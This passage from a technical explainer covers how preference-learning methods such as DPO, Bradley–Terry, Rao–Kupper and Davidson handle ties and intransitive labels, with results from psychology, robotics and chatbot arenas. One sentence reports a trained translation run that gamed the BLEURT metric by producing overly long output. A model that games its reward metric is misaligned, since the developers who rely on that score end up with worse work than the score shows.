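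The team inferred all the ties from automatic scores, not human labels. For translation, it sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. It treated the best and worst as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, where people had already chosen winners, the team first trained a model with ordinary DPO on all the pairs. For each post, it then counted the pair with the smallest gap between the model's scores as tied, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data. To check this, the team swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained ordinary DPO again. An automatic judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 58.6% of the time before the swap and 60.9% after, so the recorded winners in those pairs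 carried little useful information.

The table's translation column gives each method's best BLEURT score on Chinese–English. The number in brackets is the smallest KL divergence from the starting model at which the method reached that score. The last column gives the standard deviation of the fitted gap on new tied translations with β = 0.1.

| Training | Translation | Best win rate, summaries | Win rate at β = 0.3 | Spread of gaps on ties |
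|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 71.5% | 63.7% | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties added as wins | 66.6 (18) | 69.5% | 58.6% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 67.1 (12) | 68.0% | 68.0% | 1.3 |
| Davidson, ties added | 67.1 (13) | 71.5% | 68.8% | 2.0 |

The first translation score leaves out one run that reached 67.7 by exploiting BLEURT. That run's output was three times as long as the reference translations and worse than the starting model's on two other measures.

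The tie-aware versions produced translations as good as those from DPO on clear pairs alone, while changing the model less than half as much. The results for summaries are similar but noisier. With the distance held to about 10 to 12, both tie-aware versions won 67–68% of comparisons, against 64% for DPO on clear pairs. Each win rate comes from only 256 summaries, so it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and every run used the same random seed. On French–English translation, the best BLEURT scores of all four methods were within 0.2 of each other. On BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases, the best tie-aware systems scored 36.1 and 37.8, below the 38.9 of DPO on clear pairs.

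The clearest benefit is in recognising ties. With β = 0.1, the team used the fitted gaps and the Rao–Kupper formulas to classify new translation pairs as clear or tied. The model trained only on clear pairs classified 87% of the clear pairs correctly but only 33% of the ties. The Rao–Kupper version classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties correctly. A model trained only on clear preferences tends to give very large gaps to nearly equal pairs, so it predicts that one translation is almost certain to win.

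These experiments omit a simpler alternative, which is ordinary DPO with ties counted as half-wins and β halved. Davidson's model with ν = 1 is equivalent to counting ties as half-wins, so this alternative would have had the same loss as the Davidson version, up to a constant factor. The experiments compare the Davidson version only with DPO that records the slightly better response in a tied pair as a full win. They therefore show that giving tied pairs a full winner is harmful, but not that a developer needs a new model to avoid this.

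The experiments also can't establish whether the threshold is the right account of a tie. In translation, every label came from a single BLEURT score, and each sentence contributed only two pairs, which can't form a loop. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods still need testing on human-labelled ties and suggest that tuning ν would probably improve the results. Others have also tried labels with three outcomes. For example, in *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace Bradley–Terry with their own model that allows ties, because labels are noisy and ties are frequent.

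### An "About Equal" button for robots

Robotics researchers had used a similar threshold some years earlier. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that learns a person's reward function by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. They added an "About Equal" option with a "minimum perceivable difference" δ, citing a 1977 paper by Krishnan on thresholds of indifference. Their formulas are those of Rao and Kupper with δ in place of α. They set δ to 1, so the model gives identical movements a 46% chance of being judged "About Equal".

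The "About Equal" option matters more in this setting because the robot chooses its own questions. One popular method, volume removal, favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with a forced choice, showing the same movement twice is an optimal question under this method because the answer is random, even though it reveals nothing. With the "About Equal" option, identical movements are no longer optimal. A better remedy is to choose questions by information gain, which also accounts for how sure the person will be of the answer.

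In simulations, the extra button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, but the simulated users followed the same formulas that the robot assumed. The team offered real people only forced choices, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot. The team also asked participants whether they could tell the options apart, and volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart. The paper also describes how a robot could learn each user's δ along with the reward instead of fixing it in advance.

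### Graded labels and ordinal rewards

More cutoffs allow for more than three labels. A labeller might say "slightly better" when the perceived gap is above α₁, "better" above α₂ and "much better" above α₃. The probability of "better" or stronger is σ(g − α₂). The Rao–Kupper model is the case with one cutoff. In HelpSteer3-Preference, where annotators could not call a tie, the lowest cutoff would be 0. Without noise, each cutoff defines a semiorder, and the pairs labelled "much better" are a subset of those labelled "better" or stronger. Graded labels therefore give several members of the nested family at once, without repeats. Fang and colleagues list ordinal models of this kind in the same family as Bradley–Terry, because the probabilities still depend only on the score gap.

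In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model grades individual responses instead of comparisons, giving a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that response x beats response y is the chance that a rating drawn for x is higher than one drawn independently for y. If x gets a 4 or a 5 with equal probability, and y a 3 or a 4, then x wins 75% of the time and the ratings are equal the other 25%. That 25% would be a natural probability for a tie, but the training data contain only winners and losers, so the loss treats equal ratings as a failure to predict the winner. Bradley–Terry is a special case of the continuous version, in which the ratings for every response follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and only its position varies between responses.

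The paper also uses coarser labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to link parts of the scale to absolute quality, which pairwise comparisons alone can't do. Averaged over four benchmarks, its best model scored 74.2, against 68.6 for a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters. However, the underlying language models differ. On one of the benchmarks, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher, at 68.3 against 65.3 for the best ordinal model.

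An ordinal reward of this kind is more than a scalar with noise. The long, uneven answer that tied with three others in the crash example could have a wide spread of ratings, and the short answers narrow ones. The pairs in which one response is certain to beat the other then form an interval order. Preferences can also form a cycle. For example, three responses could have the equally likely ratings 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. If the developer averages each distribution to train a chatbot, all three responses get a reward of 5.

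## Evidence on human ties and intransitivity

Psychologists have looked for cycles of strict preference for more than fifty years, mostly in choices between gambles. They know less about ties, because most of their experiments did not let people declare one. Public datasets of chatbot comparisons contain many ties, but each vote usually covers only one pair of answers to a question, which is too few to test for semiorders.

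### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce preference cycles. He used five gambles, each offering a chance of winning a prize and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

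Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made the chances of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing a with e, whose chances differed more. This rule is a lexicographic semiorder, with the chance of winning as the first criterion and the prize as the second.

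Tversky screened eighteen Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with no option to say they were indifferent. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember.

One student chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose e over a 85% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, x beats z at least half the time. Tversky's test found the violations significant for five of those six. Another student described the decision rule almost exactly as Tversky had predicted it. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

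In a new group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning. We would expect this drop if the cycles depend on differences that people overlook or disregard.

In a second experiment, students compared hypothetical college applicants on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, and chose the gaps between applicants to suit each student's apparent threshold. The students' choices were intransitive for 31% of the triples of applicants. The best-fitting probabilities that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%.

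Both experiments selected people who were likely to produce cycles, because Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles were possible. The results therefore don't indicate how common cycles are.

### Cycles or changing preferences?

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that majority cycles don't show that anyone has intransitive preferences. They imagine a professor who teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and always chooses the nearest of three meeting places. The professor ranks them abc on Mondays, bca on Wednesdays and cab on Fridays. Each ranking is transitive, but over a term the professor prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each two thirds of the time. A labeller who cares most about accuracy one day, tone the next and brevity the day after could produce the same kind of cycle.

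They therefore tested a model in which every choice comes from a transitive ranking without ties, but the ranking can change from one choice to the next. The model implies that, for any three options,

P(x beats y) + P(y beats z) − P(x beats z) ≤ 1.

For forced choices among up to five options, the model requires nothing else.

Tversky's third student chose d over e every time and a over d 60% of the time. If each choice came from a ranking, a would have to rank above e whenever it ranked above d, so the student should have chosen a over e at least 60% of the time, but did so only 25% of the time. The student who chose e over a 85% of the time also broke the inequality, but by less, choosing a over e 3 times in 20 when the minimum was 6. That difference could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation only for the third student.

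They also point out that Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's test in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's article in 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

They then applied their test to 107 other datasets that pooled choices from many people. Four showed significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. Among earlier studies that gave each individual the same choices many times, one found no significant violations in five people and another found them in four of 12 birds.

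Finally, they ran a new experiment with 18 students, without screening them. The students compared gambles within three sets of five: an updated version of Tversky's set, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Each student chose between each pair 20 times. Only one student violated the model significantly, in two of the three sets. The test was fairly sensitive, since it rejected 77% of randomly chosen alternatives to the model in simulations.

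These results suggest that stable cycles of strict preference are rare, at least for gambles, but we can learn very little about ties from them. A person who flips a coin for every pair passes the test, because 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 is less than 1. With up to five options, a person whose strict preferences are transitive and who flips a coin between tied options also passes, even if the ties form a 2+2 or 3+1 pattern.

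### Why counting cycles is misleading

Many studies measure intransitivity by counting cycles, but the count depends heavily on how often people are close to indifferent. In the new experiment, each student's choices in each set contained 200 triples, of which about 50 would be cyclic if the choices were made by coin flip. One student had 55 cyclic triples in one set and still fitted the model, while the student who violated it had 29 in one set and 46 in another.

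The count also depends on where an inconsistency occurs. Suppose someone's labels follow a ranking of 102 items except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart in the ranking, and 100 if they are the first and the last. Changing one label restores transitivity in both cases, so the minimum number of label changes is a better measure. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) likewise objected to the numerical index that *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a neuroscience study, had used to identify intransitive people, and reclassified the participants with formal models.

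*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) separates the log-odds of winning into differences between scores and a cyclic remainder. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 0.5 for a over c. The closest scores for a, b and c are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, whose differences predict log-odds of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the same pairs. The remainder is a cycle of strength 0.5 in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The model measures both whether a cyclic part exists and how strong it is, but it excludes ties.

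### The dispute over errors

In a reply in *Psychological Review*, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected to the assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) had instead assumed that a person's preferences stay the same throughout a block of trials and that random errors account for the rest of the variation.

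The percentage for each pair doesn't record which choices occurred together. Suppose a person has the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a in half the blocks and the reverse cycle in the other half. Every pair splits 50–50, so the person passes the test of Regenwetter and colleagues even though their preferences were never transitive. Someone who alternated between the rankings abc and cba would produce the same percentages, so only the pattern of choices within each block distinguishes the two people.

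*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) raises the same problem with a more recent experiment. Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people 11 sets of three gambles. Each set was designed to create a cycle if people choose the gamble in each pair that is more likely to pay more. The three sets of ratings that formed a cycle in the ordinal reward example have this property. Butler and Pogrebna found apparent violations of both weak stochastic transitivity and the inequality above. Birnbaum argues that neither test can properly compare transitive and intransitive models when people's preferences vary.

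The two sides disagree less about Tversky's mechanism, the lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum (2010) tested it in three new ways and found that few people's choices fitted any version of it. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, compared it with transitive models in three experiments and found little evidence against transitivity, though people varied a lot.

Preferences can also be unstable yet transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on people with damage to part of the frontal lobes, who chose 15 times between each pair of items. Their choices varied but remained consistent with transitive rankings.

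### Experiments with an "indifferent" answer

Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people express indifference. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012) did this in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*. According to the documentation of their data, *regenwetter2012*, participants could choose option 1, option 2 or "indifferent", and they compared each pair 45 times in each of three sets of gambles. The paper's model assumes that each answer comes from a weak order, which can change from one answer to the next. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober concluded that people's choices fit this model and that researchers should study weak orders instead of developing new intransitive models.

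This seems to favour the sign rule over the threshold rule, because ties in a weak order are transitive. If a beats c in such a ranking, b cannot tie with both, so either a beats b or b beats c. The model therefore requires

P(a ≻ c) ≤ P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c).

A labeller who always gives the mortgage labels a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c violates this inequality as badly as possible, with 1 on the left and 0 on the right. But a labeller with a noisier threshold may satisfy it. Take a labeller who follows the Rao–Kupper model with utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 and a threshold of 1. With noise of size 0.1, a beats c 88% of the time, while a beats b and b beats c only 2% of the time each, which violates the inequality. With noise of size 1, a beats c 55% of the time, and a beats b and b beats c 40% of the time each, which satisfies it. So these experiments are evidence against a sharp threshold, but they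 don't rule out a noisy one.

Gambles may also be poorly suited to studying differences that people can't detect. Luce's coffee drinker can't taste a hundredth of a cube of sugar, but someone who is indifferent between a bigger prize and a better chance of winning usually knows how the gambles differ. Comparisons of text probably include both kinds of tie.

The data are public, so a researcher could test for semiorders. Each set has five gambles, which make ten pairs. The researcher could take a person's most common answer for each pair and check whether the ten answers form a semiorder. Random answers would pass only 4% of the time. A semiorder that was not a weak order would be evidence of the intransitive ties that Luce described. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a person's most common answers can form a cycle when their ranking changes.

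### People who can't decide between two robots

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey et al., 2025) came closer to measuring a JND in feedback for machine learning. Five people watched a reference video of a four-legged robot walking and two videos of it walking in other ways. They said which of the two was closer to the reference, or answered "Can't decide". The researchers had trained the robot to walk in all 25 combinations of five body heights and five tilt angles. Everyone answered the same 105 questions.

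The team measured how easy each question was by the difference between the two movements' distances from the reference. Each 8 cm of height or 4 degrees of tilt away from the reference adds 0.14 to a movement's distance. When the difference was small, people answered "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. That share fell as the difference grew, and nobody gave this answer above 0.4, or about three such steps. When people chose a movement, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always above 0.3.

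A noisy threshold would produce results like these. For example, a Rao–Kupper labeller with a threshold of 1.6, comparing two movements whose scores differ by 0.84, would call a tie 60% of the time, choose correctly 32% of the time and choose wrongly 8% of the time. Movements that look quite different can also tie. A robot that is 8 cm too high and one that is 8 cm too low are equally far from the reference.

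But other explanations are possible. Participants could weigh height and tilt as they liked, so some may have been undecided because one robot had the better height and the other the better tilt. The results are also averages over five people. If each person had a sharp threshold but the thresholds differed, the average would still fall gradually.

The 105 comparisons among 25 movements contain many loops, so a researcher with the individual answers could use the cycle test to check whether each person's labels fit a scalar with a threshold.

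Other projects choose a threshold themselves. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used continuous ratings that 50 people gave while watching an AI agent learn to play three games. In two of the games, people's ratings of similar behaviour varied widely, which Ji and Chen attribute to people expecting more of the agent over time. They therefore compared only ratings given within the same five seconds, and counted two ratings as a tie if they differed by less than 5% of the scale. Ties made this way always form a semiorder within each five-second window, so they are not evidence that people have such a threshold.

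### Draws in chatbot arenas

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and then choose the better one or call a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied about 160,000 of these comparisons from three Arena datasets covering text, web search and images. Roughly 30–40% were draws.

Rating systems such as Elo treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions of later battles, including draws, by 0.5–3% on average, depending on the rating system. For example, Elo's accuracy on the web search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference.

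The team had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The closeness of the competing models' ratings hardly mattered, since draws were only 4–11% less likely even among the 10% of battles with the largest rating differences.

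People could be calling draws because two answers are close in value even if the models' ratings are almost useless for predicting draws, since a rating is an average over many questions and the user judges only two particular answers. Suppose a user calls a draw exactly when the difference in value between two answers is below a threshold, and that this difference is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 3 thresholds. If the models are equally good on average, 26% of battles are draws. If one model is better by a whole threshold on average, it wins two thirds of the battles that aren't draws, but the share of draws only falls to 25%.

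The results for easy and objective questions fit this account. If both models correctly name the capital of France, there isn't much room for one answer to be better. But the user may also notice a difference and not care about it. Each battle has only one pair of answers, so we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

The finding about ignoring draws also applies to chatbots, not to their individual responses. A draw on an easy question may give little information about which chatbot is better overall, but it is still evidence that the two answers should have similar rewards.

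*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared the content of the answers in 5,103 battles between chatbots that search the web. GPT-4.1 listed the facts that a good answer should contain, about 12 per question, and scored each answer by which of them it included. The answer that users preferred tended to include more of the facts. When users called a tie, the difference between the two scores was most often near zero.

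But fact scores only partly explain the ties. The team counted a difference in scores below 0.07 as a tie. In about two thirds of the battles that users had tied, one answer was ahead on facts by more than this cutoff, with the wins split about equally between the two models. Users may have missed the extra facts, found them unimportant, or thought the other answer made up for them in some other way.

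### Ties from AI judges

Developers often replace human labellers with a language model, which may label far fewer comparisons as ties. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge the same battles. Users had called 20.5% of them ties and said both answers were bad in another 11.4%, so nearly a third of the human labels were ties in the broad sense. GPT-4.1 labelled only 4.25% of the battles as ties.

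When users had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed 66% of the time and picked the other answer 32% of the time, which leaves about 2% for ties. We can infer from the totals that it called a tie in roughly 9% of the battles where users had not picked a winner. It was therefore more likely to call a tie when users had, but it missed about nine in ten of the users' ties.

The instructions may explain some of this gap. GPT-4.1's prompt defined a tie narrowly, as two answers that cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Users had no such rule and had a separate button for two bad answers. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer judges may behave differently.

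If a developer trains a reward model on labels from a judge like this, many pairs that people consider tied will have a winner. The judge may detect finer differences than people do, or it may pick a winner more or less arbitrarily. To find out which, the developer can repeat each comparison several times with the answers in both orders. If the choices are arbitrary, they will often change.

Researchers can test AI judges the same way they test people. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026) applies both weak stochastic transitivity and the model of changing rankings to language models. It notes that neither condition implies the other. The professor with three meeting places satisfies only the model of changing rankings, while someone who chooses a over b and b over c 90% of the time, but a over c only 70% of the time, satisfies only weak stochastic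 transitivity. Both tests assume a forced choice, so they can't show whether a judge's ties are transitive.

### How to test for semiorders in AI feedback

A direct test of whether a person's labels form semiorders would need at least four responses per prompt, a label for every pair, and a tie option. For example, each labeller could compare all six pairs of four responses for each of 100 prompts. These 600 comparisons would take each labeller ten hours at one minute per comparison.

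Some responses should be likely to produce intransitive ties. In half of the sets, the four responses could be versions of one answer with zero, one, two and three wordy paragraphs. Tversky's results show that the size of the steps matters, so the researchers should first run a pilot to find a step size that people usually don't notice. If each step is 0.6 of a JND, the threshold rule predicts that neighbouring versions tie and that the other three pairs get strict labels, a pattern the sign rule can't produce. The other half could contain a correct and a flawed answer in each of two formats, which may lead to a 2+2 pattern.

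The labeller should compare all six pairs from a set in one session, so that a change of standards between sessions can't create a false pattern. Mixing in comparisons from other prompts would make earlier answers harder to remember. The labeller should then repeat the whole task on another day, which would let the researchers separate errors from stable preferences, as Birnbaum recommends.

The simplest sign of intransitive ties is a pair of ties, x ~ y and y ~ z, with a strict preference between x and z. If a labeller gives the same three labels on two different days, the ties are probably intransitive.

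The researchers could then count how many sets of four contain no forbidden pattern or cycle. A perfect threshold labeller would pass on all 100 prompts. A labeller who calls a tie unless one response is better on both of two unrelated qualities would pass on about 88. The pass rate for random labels depends on the share of ties. Someone who calls a tie 35% of the time and otherwise picks a winner at random passes 26% of the time, and this rises to 45% with 60% ties, so the researchers should compare each labeller with random labels that have the same share of ties.

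Noise would make even a threshold labeller fail on some prompts, so recurring failures matter most. A person who pressed the three buttons at random would have a 1 in 729 chance of repeating all six labels in a set. If a labeller produces the same 2+2 pattern on both days, a fixed threshold probably doesn't explain it. The researchers could then ask whether the tied responses seemed equally good or merely hard to compare.

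## What a Bradley–Terry model gets wrong when ties come from a threshold

Suppose one labeller's labels fit a scalar with a threshold perfectly, and a developer trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on them. The model might put the responses in the wrong order. It might order them correctly but score two tied responses further apart than a winner and a loser. Or it might predict a near-certain winner for a pair that the labeller couldn't separate. Which of these happens depends on how the developer treats ties and how often the labeller compared each pair.

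### Three ways to fit the mortgage labels

Take the three mortgage answers again, with a ≻ c, a ~ b and b ~ c, and count each tie as half a win for each side. By symmetry the gap between a and b equals the gap between b and c. If we call it d, the loss is

loss = −log σ(2d) − log σ(d) − log σ(−d).

Its slope is zero when σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.5, which gives d ≈ 0.756. The left side is a's expected score from its two comparisons under the model, and the right side is its actual score, one point for its win and half a point for its tie. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) notes that expected and observed wins always match at the best fit.

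As before, the model predicts that a beats b 68% of the time and c 82% of the time. A labeller forced to choose would split evenly between a and b and always pick a over c, so the first figure is too high and the second is too low. Rescaling the scores can't fix both errors. Doubling them raises the second figure to 95%, but also raises the first to 82%. The scores still put the items in the right order, so the result fits Butler and Whelan's advice that half-wins can work well for estimating strengths but not probabilities.

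If the developer drops the ties, only a ≻ c remains and the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between a and c grows. The fitted probability that a beats c therefore approaches 1. In Butler and Whelan's terms, b's chance of beating a or c is "arbitrary". They cite Ford's 1957 proof that the scores are finite unless the items can be split into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. Counting each tie as half a win for both items prevents such a split here.

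In practice, scores stay finite because training stops, and Fang and colleagues mention penalizing large scores as another way to keep them finite. The gap between a and c then depends on the stopping time or the penalty, not on the labeller. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that DPO has the same problem.

Forcing a choice gives yet another result. Suppose the labeller flips one coin for each tie. There are four equally likely outcomes:

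- a ≻ b and b ≻ c: the order is right, but every gap grows without limit.
- a ≻ b and c ≻ b: b comes last, again with unlimited gaps.
- b ≻ a and b ≻ c: b comes first, again with unlimited gaps.
- b ≻ a and c ≻ b: the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal.

So one round of coin flips gives the right order only a quarter of the time. With many flips per pair, the fit approaches the half-win scores. At 100 flips per pair, the gap between neighbouring answers has a standard error of about 0.18.

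Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove the general version. Labelling a pair 0.5 gives the same expected loss as picking the winner by a fair coin flip, but it adds less noise, so the model is less able to fit chance patterns. They tested this by converting a large reward model's win probabilities into either winners drawn at random with those probabilities or labels of 0, 0.5 and 1. Small models trained on the three-level labels scored 80.2% and 85.8% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 76.7% and 82.4% for those trained on random winners. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the difference was under half a percentage point.

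### When the order is right

A result by Siththaranjan and colleagues explains why the mortgage answers come out in the correct order. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their total wins. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) includes a proof, which also works when a tie counts as half a win for each item.

For threshold labels, ranking responses by total points gives the order of the trace, because a response that ranks higher in the trace does at least as well in every comparison and better in at least one. With complete and balanced comparisons, the model therefore recovers the labeller's hidden order, even though it doesn't include a threshold.

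One applied study suggests that the order also depends fairly little on how the developer handles ties. *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley–Terry Model* (2020) ranks small districts in Tanzania by deprivation, using comparisons that include ties. Its main analysis picks a random winner for each tie. Counting each tie as half a win for each district instead gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.993 with the original, and dropping the ties gave 0.995. However, that dataset pools many comparisons, while a chatbot prompt may have only a few.

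The guarantee fails when some pairs have more comparisons than others. Suppose five answers have these labels:

a ≻ b, b ~ c, c ≻ d, d ~ e, e ~ a.

Utilities of 1.8, 0.6, 1.4, 0 and 0.9 fit the labels with a threshold of 1. Any utilities that fit must put a above c, because a is more than 1 above b and c is at most 1 above b. If each label occurs once, the half-win fit also puts a above c, by 0.44. But if the dataset contains ten copies of each of the last three labels and one copy of each of the first two, the fit puts c above a by 2.7 and predicts that c would beat a 94% of the time.

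This happens because the loss sums over comparisons. The ten copies of c ≻ d push c far above d, and the ten copies of each tie keep d, e and a close together. Only a ≻ b and b ~ c together place a above c, and they have little weight because each appears once. Under the threshold rule, repeating a label adds no information, so the extra copies shouldn't change anything.

### Ties with larger gaps than wins

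If the fitted scores put the answers in the right order, a developer might also want to recover the ties by choosing a cutoff and calling any smaller gap a tie. This works for the five mortgage answers in the staircase table. When ties count as half-wins, their fitted scores are 3.49, 2.27, 1.74, 1.22 and 0. The largest gap between tied answers is 1.22 and the smallest gap between answers with a strict label is 1.74, so a cutoff of 1.5 reproduces all ten labels.

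It doesn't always work. Suppose a labeller who has a threshold of 1 and makes no errors compares every pair among 14 answers, ten of which are weak and nearly identical.

| Answer | Utility | Points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.2 | 12.5 | 5.40 |
| b | 1.5 | 12 | 4.68 |
| c | 1.1 | 11 | 3.44 |
| d | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| Ten weak answers | 0 | 5 each | 0 |

Answers c and d tie because their utilities differ by 0.9, but their fitted gap is 3.26. Answer a beats c, but their fitted gap is 1.96. The model gives the higher-scored answer a 96% chance of winning in the tied pair and an 88% chance in the pair with a clear winner, so no cutoff on the fitted gap can reproduce both labels.

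The ten weak answers cause this because c beats all of them and d ties with all of them. The Bradley–Terry model treats these results as ten separate pieces of evidence that c is much better than d, but under the threshold rule, ten copies of an answer provide no more evidence than one. A developer who samples many responses from the same chatbot could easily end up with near-copies like these.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether the gaps between a reward model's scores are out of proportion. Its "Ties" subset contains questions with several correct answers. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. But the test treats all the correct answers as equally good, so its ties are transitive. A model could pass and still give c and d a large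 gap.

### The bias from a noisy threshold

So far the labeller has made no errors. Liu, Ge and Zhu, who proposed the Rao–Kupper loss for reward models, also worked out what happens when a Rao–Kupper labeller has to choose a winner and picks at random whenever they would have called a tie. Let g be the true gap between two responses, and let ν be the Rao–Kupper tie parameter, which they write as θ. With unlimited data on that pair, the Bradley–Terry gap is

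fitted gap = g + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−g)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−g))].

The logarithm has the opposite sign to g, so the fitted gap is too small, by at most log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.51 for ν = 3.

We can see where the formula comes from by writing the probability of choosing x as a win plus half a tie. With α = log ν, this simplifies to

P(x chosen) = ½σ(g − α) + ½σ(g + α),

the average of two logistic curves, one shifted right by α and the other shifted left. The average is flatter than a single logistic curve, so a Bradley–Terry model interprets the choices as evidence of a smaller gap.

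When the true gap between two responses is small, the fitted gap is 1 − p² times the true one, where p is the probability that equally good responses tie. With ν = 3, p is 50% and the fitted gap is 25% too small. If p is 30%, the fitted gap is only 9% too small.

Dropping the ties instead makes the fitted gaps too large. The model is then fitted only to the wins and losses, and for a Rao–Kupper labeller these are more lopsided than the true gap implies. Small gaps are multiplied by 1 + p, and large ones increase by up to α. The table gives the fitted gaps for ν = 3.

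| True gap | Ties as half-wins or coin flips | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 5.05 |

These errors depend on the labeller following Rao and Kupper's model. If the labeller follows Davidson's model instead, dropping the ties gives the correct gap, and counting each tie as half a win for each side gives exactly half the gap when ν = 1. A developer who doesn't know which model describes the labeller therefore doesn't know whether dropping ties exaggerates the gaps.

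### Correcting the bias

A developer who knows ν can correct the fit to forced choices by replacing σ in the loss with the averaged curve. The reward gap that best fits the choices is then the true one.

As Liu, Ge and Zhu describe it, their algorithm adjusts the gap in the other direction. At each training step, it treats the current reward gap as already shrunk, computes the larger gap that would have shrunk to it, and uses that larger gap in the ordinary loss. With unlimited data and ν = 3, a true gap of 1 produces choices with log-odds of 0.77. The larger gap therefore settles at 0.77 and the reward gap at 0.58, which is further from the true gap than the 0.77 learned with no correction.

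The algorithm did improve results in their experiments. When they trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with DPO, the adjustment with ν = 5 raised its accuracy at predicting the recorded winner from 53.3% to 60.4%. When they trained a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, with the adjustment, AI judges preferred its answers to those of ordinary DPO in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. But neither result shows whether the gaps are the right size. The adjustment also changes how strongly each pair affects training, which might explain the improvement.

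A simulation with a known reward function is a better test of the theory. Liu, Ge and Zhu generated labels from the Rao–Kupper model and trained two copies of the same network. One used the Rao–Kupper loss and kept the ties, and the other used the Bradley–Terry loss with a randomly chosen winner for each tie. The Rao–Kupper network's reward gaps were closer to the true gaps, but only by 0.021, 0.024 and 0.035 on average for ν of 2, 5 and 10. The formula's upper bounds on the error for those values are 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62.

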